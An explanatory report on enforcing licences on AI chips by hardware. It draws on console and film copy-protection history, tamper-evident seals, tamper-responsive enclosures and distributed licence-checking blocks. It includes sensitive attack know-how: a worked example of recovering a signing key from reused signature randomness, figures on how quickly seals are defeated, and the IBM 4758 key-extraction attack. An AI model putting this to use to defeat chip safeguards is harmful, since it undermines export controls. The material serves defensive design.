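Here is an example with small invented numbers. Let *n* = 23 and *r* = 3, and let two files with fingerprints 10 and 4 have *s* values of 20 and 6. All the arithmetic is mod 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 23. Then *k* = (10 − 4)/(20 − 6) = 6/14. Since 14 × 5 = 70, which leaves remainder 1, dividing by 14 is the same as multiplying by 5. So *k* = 6 × 5 = 30, which leaves 7. The private key is *d* = (20 × 7 − 10)/3 = 130/3. Since 130 leaves remainder 15, *d* = 15/3 = 5. As a check, (10 + 3 × 5)/7 gives 20, the first file's *s* value. In the real scheme *n* has about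 48 digits, but a computer can do the same calculation almost instantly.

Four days after the talk, George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, published the console's root key, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Anyone with that key could make code look as if Sony had signed it.

Sony made the mistake on its own computers, so the console's owner did not need to open the chip or glitch it. A chip maker can avoid it by calculating *k* from the private key and the file, as is now common, instead of relying on a random number generator. It can also check before each release that no two signatures share the same *r*.

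The group found another flaw in the code for revoking compromised software. The console copied a list of revoked programs into protected memory, and relied on a size written in the list to decide how much to copy. If that size was too large, the copied data overwrote the program reading the list, which let the hackers extract encryption keys. A revocation list for AI chips would also be a file that the owner can tamper with, so the code that reads it needs as much scrutiny as the licence check.

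### Why hackers bother

The slides compare how long various devices remained unbroken.

| Device | Year | Time until hackers broke it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux and homemade software |
| PSP | 2004 | 2 months | Homemade software |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux and homemade software |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Homemade software and use on other networks |
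| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Homemade software |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | Homemade software and piracy |

The slides list piracy as a motive only for the PlayStation 3. In most of the other cases in the table, the hackers wanted something else, but pirated software followed. The PlayStation 3 originally let owners install Linux. Sony dropped the option from a new model in 2009 and removed it from older consoles in 2010. The group therefore argues that the time taken to hack the PlayStation 3 should be counted from when Sony closed it, which gives 12 months rather than four years.

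The people making this argument wanted Linux, and the PlayStation 3 also had more protections than most of the other devices. But the most skilled hobbyists plausibly left it alone while they could do what they liked with it. A restriction on AI chips that hindered university researchers might similarly give capable people a reason to break it, and smugglers could use what those people published. Fewer capable people would try to break a licence check that honest owners hardly noticed.

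### Selling a break to people without the skill

Most console owners can't recover a private key or find a flaw in a chip, so they can't use a break until someone turns it into a product. For the Wii, that product was the Homebrew Channel, a free program for running unofficial software. It had a million users by the end of 2010, and Nintendo's nine firmware updates in three years had not eliminated it. About 30 million of the 73 million Wiis sold had a flaw in their start-up code.

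Owners could jailbreak the PlayStation 3 with PSJailbreak, a device that plugged into its USB port. Other people soon sold copies of it. Sony fixed the flaw in a firmware update, but hackers extracted the keys to a service mode meant for repair centres, and somebody leaked the accompanying service program. Owners could then return to the older, vulnerable firmware. An AI chip maker would need repair tools too, and could limit this danger by making each tool work only on one specified chip and only for a short time.

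The Xbox 360's main processor was harder to attack. In 2011 hackers published a way to glitch it with a precisely timed reset signal so that it accepted altered start-up code. Sellers made small circuit boards that produced the signal, and repair shops soldered them into customers' consoles. Buyers didn't need to understand the attack, but each console needed its own board.

Microsoft had already been fighting an earlier modification that let the disc drive accept copied games. In November 2009 it banned many modified consoles from its online service, up to a million by some estimates. The consoles still worked offline. Microsoft also changed the hardware of later models to make the glitch harder to carry out.

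Pay-television companies could act against pirates more directly, because a viewer's smartcard had to keep receiving messages from the broadcaster. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the American satellite company DirecTV sent a signal that permanently disabled many of the hacked cards in use. It had sent the program that did this in harmless-looking pieces over the preceding months. Pirates repaired some cards and found ways around the damage, and DirecTV eventually sent its customers a new type of card.

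Replacing cards was affordable because the security was on a cheap piece of plastic, separate from the receiver. When an AI chip's licence module is on the same silicon as its computing cores, the module is much harder to bypass, but replacing it means replacing a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Companies have also pursued the sellers. In 2022 an American court sentenced Gary Bowser, a member of a group that sold devices for hacking Nintendo consoles, to 40 months in prison. This works because anyone selling to the public has to advertise, which a laboratory that unlocks chips for its own government does not have to do.

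### Broadcast encryption and traitor tracing

After CSS failed, the studios wanted a way to cancel one player's keys without affecting any other player's. This is hard to do with discs because every copy of a film is identical, and many players never connect to a network.

In 1993 Amos Fiat and Moni Naor published a general approach called *broadcast encryption*. A sender transmits one message to everybody, and everyone except a chosen set of users can decrypt it. Their method worked as long as no more than a certain number of excluded users pooled their keys. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, by Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2001), removed that limit. "Stateless" means that the player does not have to remember anything from earlier discs.

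The simpler of their two methods arranges the players in a tree. Suppose there are eight. The authority creates a key for each player, each pair (1–2, 3–4 and so on), each group of four and the whole set, which makes 15 keys. Each player gets the four keys for the groups it belongs to, so player 3 has the keys for 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8.

As long as no keys have leaked, each disc carries one copy of its disc key, encrypted with a key that all eight players share. If player 3's keys leak, new discs instead carry three copies: one encrypted with a key shared by players 5–8, one with a key shared by players 1 and 2, and one with player 4's own key. Every player except player 3 has one of these three keys and can still decrypt the disc key.

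The second method, *subset difference*, also has keys for groups such as "everyone in 1–8 except 3", so one copy is enough to exclude player 3. Each player belongs to far more groups, but it can calculate most of the groups' keys from a few hundred stored values. The table compares the methods for 2<sup>30</sup> players, about a billion, with 1,000 of them cancelled.

| Method | Values stored in each player | Encrypted copies on each disc |
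|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each player | 1 | About 1.07 billion |
| Complete tree | 31 | Up to about 20,000 |
| Subset difference | 466 | Up to 1,999 |

At 16 bytes a copy, the first method would need about 17 gigabytes, more than a DVD holds, while subset difference would need at most 32 kilobytes. Naor and colleagues calculated that subset difference could cancel about 250,000 players using the 3 megabytes set aside on DVD Audio discs, compared with 10,000 for the method then in use.

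The authority also needs to find out whose keys have leaked. In *traitor tracing*, it gets hold of a pirate player and tests it with discs that only some players can open. If a disc works for players 1–4 but contains random data for players 5–8, and the pirate player can open it, then some of the pirate player's keys came from players 1–4. The authority then splits that group and tests again. If all the keys came from one player, three tests are enough to identify it among eight players, and 30 among a billion.

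A pirate player may combine keys from several legitimate players. Naor and colleagues therefore replace the valid copies with random data, one group at a time, until the pirate player's success rate drops. At least one leaked key came from the group whose replacement caused the drop. The method doesn't require opening the pirate player, but it assumes that the player can't recognise the tests and refuse to respond.

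Even a method that traces and cancels keys perfectly can be slow to stop piracy. In *Pirate Evolution* (2007), Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu pointed out that each legitimate player has many keys, so a pirate can release them a few at a time. When the authority cancels one pirate player, the pirate sells another that uses different keys from the same source. Under the scheme used for high-definition discs, ten leaked sets of keys could supply more than 300 successive pirate players. In *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, Jin and Lotspiech worked on the related problem of keeping tracing effective after the authority has cancelled some players.

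A regulator of AI chips would have less need for broadcast encryption, because it can issue a separate licence for each chip and refuse to renew it, which requires no secret on the chip. Broadcast encryption would be more useful for encrypted firmware, since a manufacturer wants one release to work on every chip except those it has cancelled. But if a readable copy of the firmware leaks from one chip, cancelling that chip does not undo the leak.

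### How AACS cancelled keys

The high-definition formats Blu-ray and HD DVD used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which was based on subset difference. AACS had both revocation and tracing from the start, so it was a fair test of whether they worked in practice.

Hackers extracted keys from software players for PCs within months of the first discs. In February 2007 someone called Arnezami published a *processing key* that could decrypt every disc then on sale. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS*, all the discs its bloggers had seen used the same 512 processing keys, and each player could calculate one of them. The leak therefore narrowed the source to about 0.2% of possible players. If the licensing authority had used different processing keys on different discs, the leaked key would have opened fewer of them, and later leaks would have identified the player more precisely. The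 system's main tracing feature was not in use either. Some readers of the blog suspected that running it was too complicated so early, or that tracing was pointless when everyone knew which programs had leaked.

The authority tried to remove the key, which was only 16 bytes long, from the web. But Felten wrote on 1 May, in *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007), that the key was all over the web.

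Cancelling the software players' keys would have stopped law-abiding customers from watching new films. Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007) called revocation "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone with the same program, whatever they used it for. The authority instead had the software companies issue free updates with new keys. This took months because the companies also had to rewrite the programs, according to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007). Otherwise, hackers could have found the new keys by repeating the same steps. Studios reportedly postponed some films while they waited.

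The post guessed that hackers would need about three weeks to extract the new keys. If each update takes three weeks to break and three months to replace, new discs are safe for about three weeks in every sixteen, and each break also opens all the older discs. The guess was not far off. The authority announced the update in early April, and Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) appeared on 18 May.

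Schneier on Security's *AACS Cracked?* explains that AACS can cancel a cracked player even if it is kept offline, because the cancellation arrives on new discs. The owner has to accept it to watch new films. An AI chip, by contrast, can keep working without updates unless it needs licences that expire.

### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft employees, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, argued that copy protection would never stop piracy. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share files, from swapping discs to peer-to-peer networks. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

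1. Some users will have any widely distributed film, song or program in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people.

Under the first assumption, if even one expert in a million removes the protection from a film, other users can get a copy from that expert. A stronger lock may reduce the number of experts who succeed, but copies can still spread unless that number is zero. Biddle and colleagues thought that lawsuits could shut down central services such as Napster, but that people would keep sharing files with friends.

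"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" concluded that stronger protection might reduce sales. A pirated song plays on any device, while a protected one is restricted, so the paying customer gets the worse product. The paper advised companies to compete on convenience and low cost.

They also distinguished between two kinds of protection. In a "break once, break everywhere" system, an attacker can use what they learn from one device to break all similar ones. CSS was their main example, and they noted that people made T-shirts printed with code for breaking it. In a better system, breaking one device does not help an attacker break others. But this distinction matters less for films, since one broken device is enough to release a film to everyone.

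Two of their remarks suggest that the argument applies less well to chips. They excluded military and industrial secrets, which are not widely distributed. They also thought it easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect a film, because tying a program requires only resistance to tampering, while protecting a film also requires hiding a secret. A licence check that uses a public key is more like tying a program to a machine. However, they observed that hackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then.

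### One film, one chip

Copying a decrypted film costs almost nothing, so one person who decrypts it can supply everyone who wants it. Computing power can't be copied, so someone who spends a month unlocking an AI chip gains only that chip, and anyone else has to unlock their own. The first assumption of the darknet argument, that a few successes are enough, therefore does not hold for chips.

It does hold for anything about the break that people can copy, as the cases above show.

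| Case | What people could copy | What each new user needed | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | Decrypted films and DeCSS | A download | A readable copy of shared firmware |
| HDCP | The master matrix | Custom hardware | A master secret for chip keys |
| PlayStation 3 | The signing key | A download | The manufacturer's signing key |
| Xbox 360 glitch | The design of a circuit board | A board and some soldering | A glitching attachment for every chip |

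A designer who can't prevent every break should therefore try to make the remaining ones resemble the last row. Giving chips separate keys and no shared secrets is a large part of this. The PlayStation 3 had separate keys for each console, but it failed because every console also relied on a single shared key.

Some of the other differences favour the attacker. AI chips have few buyers, and each wants many chips. Console hackers had to make their products simple enough for millions of amateurs, and most owners never used them. The Homebrew Channel had a million users, about one in 73 Wii owners. If one AI chip owner in 73 unlocked their chips, it would matter little unless that owner had a very large number, such as 100,000. A large owner can also hire experts directly, so the method does not have to be easy to use.

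An AI chip is worth far more than a games console. A $300 modification would make no sense for most console owners, but it is only 1% of the price of a $30,000 GPU. States can also fund research that no hobbyist could afford, and would not need to recover the cost through sales.

Biddle and colleagues point out that even weak protection is highly effective if the people who break it form small, isolated groups. If a state kept its method for breaking the protection secret, smugglers and other states would each have to find their own. But the chip maker would lose the kind of warning that the AACS authority got from public forums.

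Chip makers probably have an advantage over film studios because their protection doesn't need to last as long. A film is worth pirating for decades, but Petrie and Aarne estimated that older AI chips stop being useful at the frontier after 2.7 to 3.9 years. Protection that lasted four years, like the PlayStation 3's, or twelve, like the Xbox One's, would cover that period. However, those consoles faced mainly hobbyists, so they are weak evidence of how long a chip would withstand a well-funded team.

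Governments can also inspect data centres, whereas film studios could not search living rooms for modified players. An inspector could open a server and find an unauthorised circuit board. Microsoft could check remotely for modifications to consoles that went online. To avoid detection, a data centre owner who admits inspectors would have to use a method that leaves no visible trace, such as altered firmware, or hide the modified chips at another site.

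## Enclosures that reveal or resist tampering

Attackers have to bring interposers, glitching coils, probe needles and lasers close to the chip. An enclosure should prevent this kind of intrusion, or at least reveal it or respond to it. A tamper-evident enclosure can be as simple as a numbered seal across a server's lid, while a tamper-responsive one needs sensors and a way to act on what they detect.

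Tamper evidence would be quicker to add. Petrie and colleagues recommend research on fitting seals and cameras to AI chips that are already in data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. They suggest borrowing methods used to monitor nuclear materials, which rely on seals and round-the-clock cameras, and note that data centres typically have the cameras already.

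### How well seals work

Seals have done badly in tests. Roger Johnston and colleagues, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne, spent years opening seals and closing them again without leaving obvious signs. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, an early Los Alamos study, covered 79 unpowered designs, and the researchers learned to defeat all of them. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) assessed 198 more seals, many of them in critical use. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, gave results for 244 designs, which one person attacked with low-tech methods:

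| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of defeating one more | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Nuclear safeguards used 19% of these seal designs. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Each extra dollar in price was associated with about a quarter of a second of extra attack time, and the correlation was weak. If the owner of a 16,000-GPU cluster had to open and reseal 2,000 servers, seals of median quality would add about 24 hours of work and $180 in materials in total.

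The people who check seals are also bad at spotting tampering. At a 2006 conference, 71 tamper-detection experts examined packaging that a college student had tampered with using simple methods. Their answers were statistically no better than guessing.

Johnston and Warner think most of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, provided that inspectors get hands-on training and know what to look for. They also propose an "anti-evidence" seal. An ordinary seal stores evidence of being opened, which an attacker can remove by repairing or replacing the seal. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret and deletes it when opened, so the attacker has nothing to repair and would need to know the secret to make a convincing copy. The parts for one prototype cost about $6. Battery life and false alarms were unsolved problems, and the researchers complained that nobody was interested in better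 seals.

### How many chips to inspect

Even a mediocre seal may be good enough if the owner has to alter thousands of chips and cannot afford to get caught once. Let *f* be the share of chips that the owner has altered, *d* the chance that an inspector recognises an altered chip, and *n* the number of chips that inspectors pick at random from a large fleet. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is

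1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the owner has altered 1% of the chips and inspectors always recognise an alteration, checking 300 chips gives a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 95%, chance of finding at least one altered chip. The next table starts with this case, for a fleet of 100,000 chips of which 1,000 are altered, and then shows cases where inspectors miss some alterations or the owner hides some of the altered chips.

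| Altered chips that inspectors can reach | Chance of recognising one | Chance that 300 checks expose the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 26% |
| 500 | 100% | 78% |
| 500 | 50% | 53% |
| 100 | 100% | 26% |
| 0 | Any | 0% |

More checks can make up for poor inspectors. If inspectors recognise half of the alterations, 600 checks bring the chance back to 95%. If they recognise a tenth, it takes about 3,000. But if the attack leaves no trace, as with the Battering RAM interposer, *d* is zero and more checks won't help.

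Inspectors can also wrongly suspect chips that nobody has tampered with. If they do this for one untouched chip in 1,000, then 300 checks of an honest owner's fleet have a 26% chance of producing at least one false accusation. An agreement would need a way to settle these cases, such as sending the chip to a laboratory that both sides trust.

Hidden chips are harder to deal with than poor inspectors. If an owner of 100,000 chips alters 1,000 and reports them as lost or scrapped, inspectors could check all the remaining 99,000 without finding an altered chip. Inspectors therefore need a register of the whole fleet, proof that retired chips no longer work, and a limit on unexplained losses. If the limit were 0.1% of the fleet, the owner could hide only 100 of the altered chips, and 300 checks would have a 93% chance of finding at least one of the other 900.

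Random checks are unlikely to catch someone who needs only a few chips. If 10 chips in 100,000 have been altered, 300 checks have about a 3% chance of finding one. An insider who opened a single server to steal a model's weights would therefore probably escape notice.

Even a 50% chance of discovery might deter a covert adversary, because a company could face prosecution and a state's rivals could abandon the treaty. An overt adversary can tear off the seals, so the device itself has to respond to tampering.

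### Detecting a drill

Banks needed such devices decades ago, because their own staff could reach the computers that held customers' PINs. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes how the protection developed. The first security modules were small computers in strong metal boxes, and opening the lid cut the power, which erased the keys. An attacker could drill through the lid, so manufacturers added light sensors and tilt sensors. Later they embedded the electronics in hard epoxy resin, but someone with a knife could scrape it away in a few minutes and attach a probe.

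IBM then wound fine wire around an experimental module before adding the resin, so that cutting through would break the wire and erase the keys. The IBM 4758, a cryptographic card that banks used, had four overlapping zigzag conductors in a plastic sheet instead. It also had a temperature sensor, because memory chilled below −20 °C can keep its contents for many minutes without power, long enough for an attacker to get through the casing. A radiation sensor guarded against X-rays, which can have a similar effect.

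A sheet of conductors like this, called a *mesh*, is still the usual way to detect drilling. A circuit inside the enclosure measures the mesh's resistance, which changes if a conductor breaks, or its capacitance, which also changes when metal comes close. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains that it is difficult to make either measurement very sensitive without getting many errors.

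Götte and Scheuermann (2026), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, improved mesh monitoring with a circuit whose components cost less than €10. The circuit sends a sharp electrical pulse into the mesh and times the echoes, which form a fingerprint of that mesh. Any damage adds an echo, whose timing shows roughly where the damage is. The circuit can distinguish echoes less than 200 trillionths of a second apart. In that time, a signal in a circuit board travels about 3 cm, or 1.5 cm each way. The mesh can be an ordinary printed circuit board. In tests with several advanced attacks, including careful soldering, the prototype detected all of them.

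A mesh has to surround whatever it protects, which is awkward for a whole server. *Anti-tamper radio* instead monitors the inside of the case with radio waves. It sends a signal between two antennas in the case and compares what arrives with an earlier recording, since any new object changes the reflections. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) reports that the method detected probing attacks on a running 19-inch server during a ten-day test.

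In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) had a robot push a 0.3 mm thick needle into a working desktop computer at 250 positions. With a radio signal 7 GHz wide, the system detected every insertion. A signal that wide may break radio regulations, but with a 20 MHz signal the system missed 77% of the insertions. They therefore added a panel of 64 small reflectors that a computer can switch between two states. Some panel settings cut the misses to 36%, while others left them at 70%. Changing the settings at random also makes it harder for an attacker to send a false signal that imitates an undisturbed computer case.

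Fans also disturb the signal, so the designer has to decide how large a change should count as an attack. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set the threshold just above the largest change they measured without a needle, which guaranteed no false alarms in their own data. Larger disturbances would occur in a server that runs for years, and raising the threshold to allow for them would leave more needles undetected.

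### Batteries, and covers that hold a key

Sensors need power even when the server is unplugged, because an attacker could otherwise disable them by unplugging it. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) explains that high-security modules have therefore relied on batteries for decades. A battery adds weight, rules out long storage, and supplies too little power for the sensors to make very sensitive measurements.

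*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from products on sale at the time or earlier. One Hewlett-Packard module used ten batteries. Manufacturers have to switch the sensors on at the factory, so a module can raise a false alarm if it gets too hot, too cold or is shaken too much on the way to the customer. They typically send modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. A module loses its keys when its battery runs out.

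Both papers propose replacing the battery with a PUF made from the enclosure. Immler and colleagues built a cover from two layers of crossing conductors on ordinary flexible circuit board. Small manufacturing differences give each crossing a slightly different capacitance, and at start-up a circuit under the cover calculates a key from these values. The key decrypts the rest of the system's secrets. Drilling through the cover while the power is off changes the values, so the circuit calculates the wrong key at the next start-up.

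The team made 115 covers and attacked several of them. The attacker loses about 3.46 bits of the key for each changed value, so the number of changed values determines how many guesses the attacker needs to recover the key.

| Attack | Values that changed | Guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.3 mm hole | At least 23 | About 2<sup>80</sup> |
| A 5 mm hole, with the cut conductors repaired | 18 | About 2<sup>62</sup> |
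| A 0.3 mm hole, with the cut conductors repaired | 8 | About 2<sup>28</sup> |

A laptop can make 2<sup>28</sup> guesses, so a small, well-repaired hole could expose the key if the attacker also read all the other values. The researchers doubted that anyone could do much through a single hole that size. A second check, which measured the absolute capacitance of each crossing, detected all three attacks.

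Petrie and Aarne point out that calculating a key from the enclosure may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. A running chip has its secrets in working memory, so it needs active sensors as well. The PUF protects the device when the power is off, which would otherwise require a battery.

### Responding to an alarm

The cheapest response to tampering is to erase the chip's keys. This stops an attacker from reading encrypted data or impersonating the chip, which is enough for verification. But an owner who wants computing power may not need the keys. If they can disable the licence check after opening the enclosure, the chip will compute as well as before.

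An attacker can easily block a tamper alarm, so Johnston and Warner suggest that the device instead send an occasional "All OK" message whose correct value changes over time and is known only to the device and the verifier. If the message doesn't arrive, the verifier investigates. Petrie and Aarne suggest the same for AI chips. This works only where someone can inspect the device in person.

To stop an overt adversary, the device has to make the chip permanently useless before the attacker can disable the sensors. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this: a stored electrical charge that overloads critical circuits, antifuses that permanently change the chip's wiring, and a thin layer of material that burns very hot. They also recommend several groups of sensors that can each trigger the response, so the attacker cannot prevent it by disabling one part.

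The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes a cruder method. Licensed specialists used small explosive charges on an old Nvidia data-centre GPU, the P100. Of eight tests, four destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The talk still calls the approach suitable for immediate use. That seems premature, because the devices would also need permits, safe containers and approval for transport, and data-centre technicians would have to work beside them.

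False alarms cost more when the response is more drastic. Suppose that each of 16,000 chips has a 1% chance per year of destroying itself by mistake. The owner would lose about 160 chips a year, or $4.8 million at $30,000 each. Over four years, the losses would reach nearly 4% of the fleet. Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2% would be a significant burden in typical cases, or 5% if regulations required the feature. Keeping the loss below 1% over four years would require fewer than one false alarm per 400 years of operation for each chip, a rate too low to verify with a ten-day test on one server.

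Ordinary faults could also trigger tamper alarms. Geerling, a technology writer, describes a commercial computer board that can permanently disable itself if someone removes its cover, if it gets too hot or too cold, or if its battery runs down. If designers set the temperature limit badly, a failed cooling pump could permanently disable thousands of chips in a data centre.

A manufacturer could reduce the cost by having the chip erase its keys and stop working until a repair centre installs new ones, but an attacker could bribe or impersonate the repair centre. A bank can accept a device that destroys its keys at the slightest sign of tampering because it keeps copies of those keys in other devices, whereas the owner of an AI chip has no spare copy of the chip.

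### The IBM 4758 and its software

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, and its highest rating is level 4. The IBM 4758 was the first device to reach level 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes one of the four, the ENFORCER SRX1, as the first cloud-ready server to receive a level 4 rating.

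The rating is only a rough guide to how well a module resists tampering. When Immler and colleagues compared level 3 and level 4 versions of Hewlett-Packard's module, the only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range. The Hewlett-Packard mesh, with conductors a millimetre wide, was much coarser than IBM's.

In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, at the University of Cambridge, extracted secret keys from an IBM 4758 without touching its casing. The card ran IBM's software for cash machines, which could export a key encrypted under another key. Most of the keys were for triple DES, which applies the older DES cipher three times using two keys. If the two keys are the same, triple DES is only as strong as DES. The software would export a strong key encrypted under a weak key of this kind, so an attacker who worked out the weak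 key could decrypt the strong one.

Finding a DES key by trial and error takes 2<sup>55</sup> guesses on average. But the card would produce large numbers of weak keys on request, and the attacker needed only one of them. Finding any one of 16,384 keys, for example, takes about 2<sup>42</sup> guesses, about 8,000 times fewer.

According to the University of Cambridge, the attack required a $995 circuit board, about two days of computing and a dishonest employee with one particular permission. Clayton and Bond report in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* that they collected the necessary data in a single ten-minute session. IBM corrected the software in February 2002. Among other changes, the card stopped exporting strong keys encrypted under weak ones.

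The level 4 casing worked, but the card still had to accept requests from outside. A sealed AI chip would also have to accept licences, firmware updates and workloads, and a mistake in handling any of them could let an attacker bypass the enclosure.

### Heat, repairs and the size of the box

IBM's later 4765 card was specified for surroundings of 10 to 35 °C. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure passes between the chip and its cooling plate, all that heat must flow through it. A flat layer raises the chip's temperature by

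Δ*T* = *PL* / (*kA*)

where *P* is the power, *L* the layer's thickness, *k* how well the material conducts heat, and *A* the area. The B200's silicon covers about 1,600 square millimetres. A plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a typical *k* of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would add 375 °C, so an ordinary mesh there is out of the question. The same thickness of silicon, which conducts about 750 times better, would add only half a degree.

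The alternative is to put the cooling plate inside the enclosure too, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the coolant through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio sensors to check the foam's shape. Liquid could also circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

Repairs are the other difficulty. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, nearly nine times a day, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Many such faults can be fixed without touching the GPU. The table assumes that 5% of chips need a physical repair each year (an invented figure) and shows how this would affect enclosures of different sizes, using the example of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that holds 72 GPUs in trays of four.

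| What the enclosure surrounds | GPUs inside | Chance of needing a repair within a year | Enclosures to open for 16,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 5% | 16,000 |
| A tray | 4 | 19% | 4,000 |
| A rack | 72 | 98% | 223 |

A rack-sized enclosure would be the quickest to design, because it would not need to fit closely around any particular chip. But technicians would have to open nearly every rack each year, and each visit would be a chance to tamper. If the racks stayed sealed for four years, about 13 of the 72 chips in each would fail. The manufacturer could include spares, which Petrie and Aarne think would be easier in an NVL72 than in Google's clusters, where a single failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

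Small enclosures do better in the last column because an attacker would have to defeat thousands more of them. But they leave more cables outside, so the chip has to encrypt what it sends. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power. Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, already encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. This removes one reason to enclose the whole rack.

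Rack enclosures may be adopted anyway, to protect models from theft. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks around the systems that hold a model's weights, and for accelerators that protect the model even during a physical attack. The owner of those racks would want the protection to work and could also lock the building. Using them would therefore give useful experience with heat and maintenance, but would be a poor test of whether an enclosure can resist its owner.

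The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware that should also stop owners from disabling governance features, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h. Nobody appears to have published a test of a tamper-responsive enclosure on a working AI server.

### AMD's protected chips

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced a line of chips called Versal tamper-resistant devices (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). AMD bonds a protective second piece of silicon, full of sensors, over the entire back of the main one, where laser attacks normally enter. If someone damages or removes this cover, the chip will not start. An improved glitch detector also detects attacks that disturb two power supplies at once.

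These chips combine ordinary processors, AI circuits and reprogrammable logic for use in defence systems, industrial equipment and networking. They are not data-centre GPUs, and the line's top speed of 369 trillion simple AI operations a second is less than a fifth of an H100's. AMD expects to have samples in the second half of 2027 and to start production in the first half of 2028.

The method might still suit a larger chip, because a thin layer of silicon would hardly obstruct cooling. AMD would have to show that the bond between the two layers conducts heat well enough and that the sensors can withstand a kilowatt of heat passing through them. The announcement mentions only that the chip would not start, not that it would be destroyed. An attacker who removed the cover would therefore have an undamaged chip and could try to defeat the circuit that detects the cover.

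## Many independent locks inside one chip

An attacker who removes the cover from one of AMD's protected chips has only one more circuit to defeat. Most licensing designs have a similar weakness, because a single check decides whether the whole chip runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading that decision over thousands of small circuits called *security blocks*. Each block controls an essential part of the chip's work and stops that part unless a fresh licence arrives. The attacker would have to defeat the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them.

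The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Its main adversary is a secret private project with perhaps $1 billion to spend. Petrie treats an open attack by a state as a harder case.

### One block, from challenge to halt

The task a block controls can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1. The block works as follows:

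1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the switch does nothing.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, the *challenge*, using a loop of gates whose timing is slightly irregular.
3. The chip's owner passes the challenge to the licensing authority.
4. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that challenge.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance.
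6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
7. At zero, the switch stops working until another licence arrives.

An old licence would work again only if the block produced the same challenge twice. To estimate how likely this is, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block a day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion licences. The paper's footnote gives 36 trillion, which would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error makes no practical difference, since the chance that a new challenge matches any earlier one is about one in 10<sup>26</sup> with the correct total and one in 10<sup>25</sup> with the footnote's.

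### How small a block can be

The circuitry for checking a signature takes up most of the block. Petrie allows 9,000 logic gates for it, at four transistors each, and rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The gate count comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011). The processor had 8,958 gates but worked with 163-bit numbers. Most signatures of this kind now use 256 bits, so a real block would probably be larger. The processor was also slow, but fast enough for a licence that lasts hours. Its main calculation took 285,000 clock cycles, and a signature check needs about two of these, which would take about half a millisecond at a billion cycles a second.

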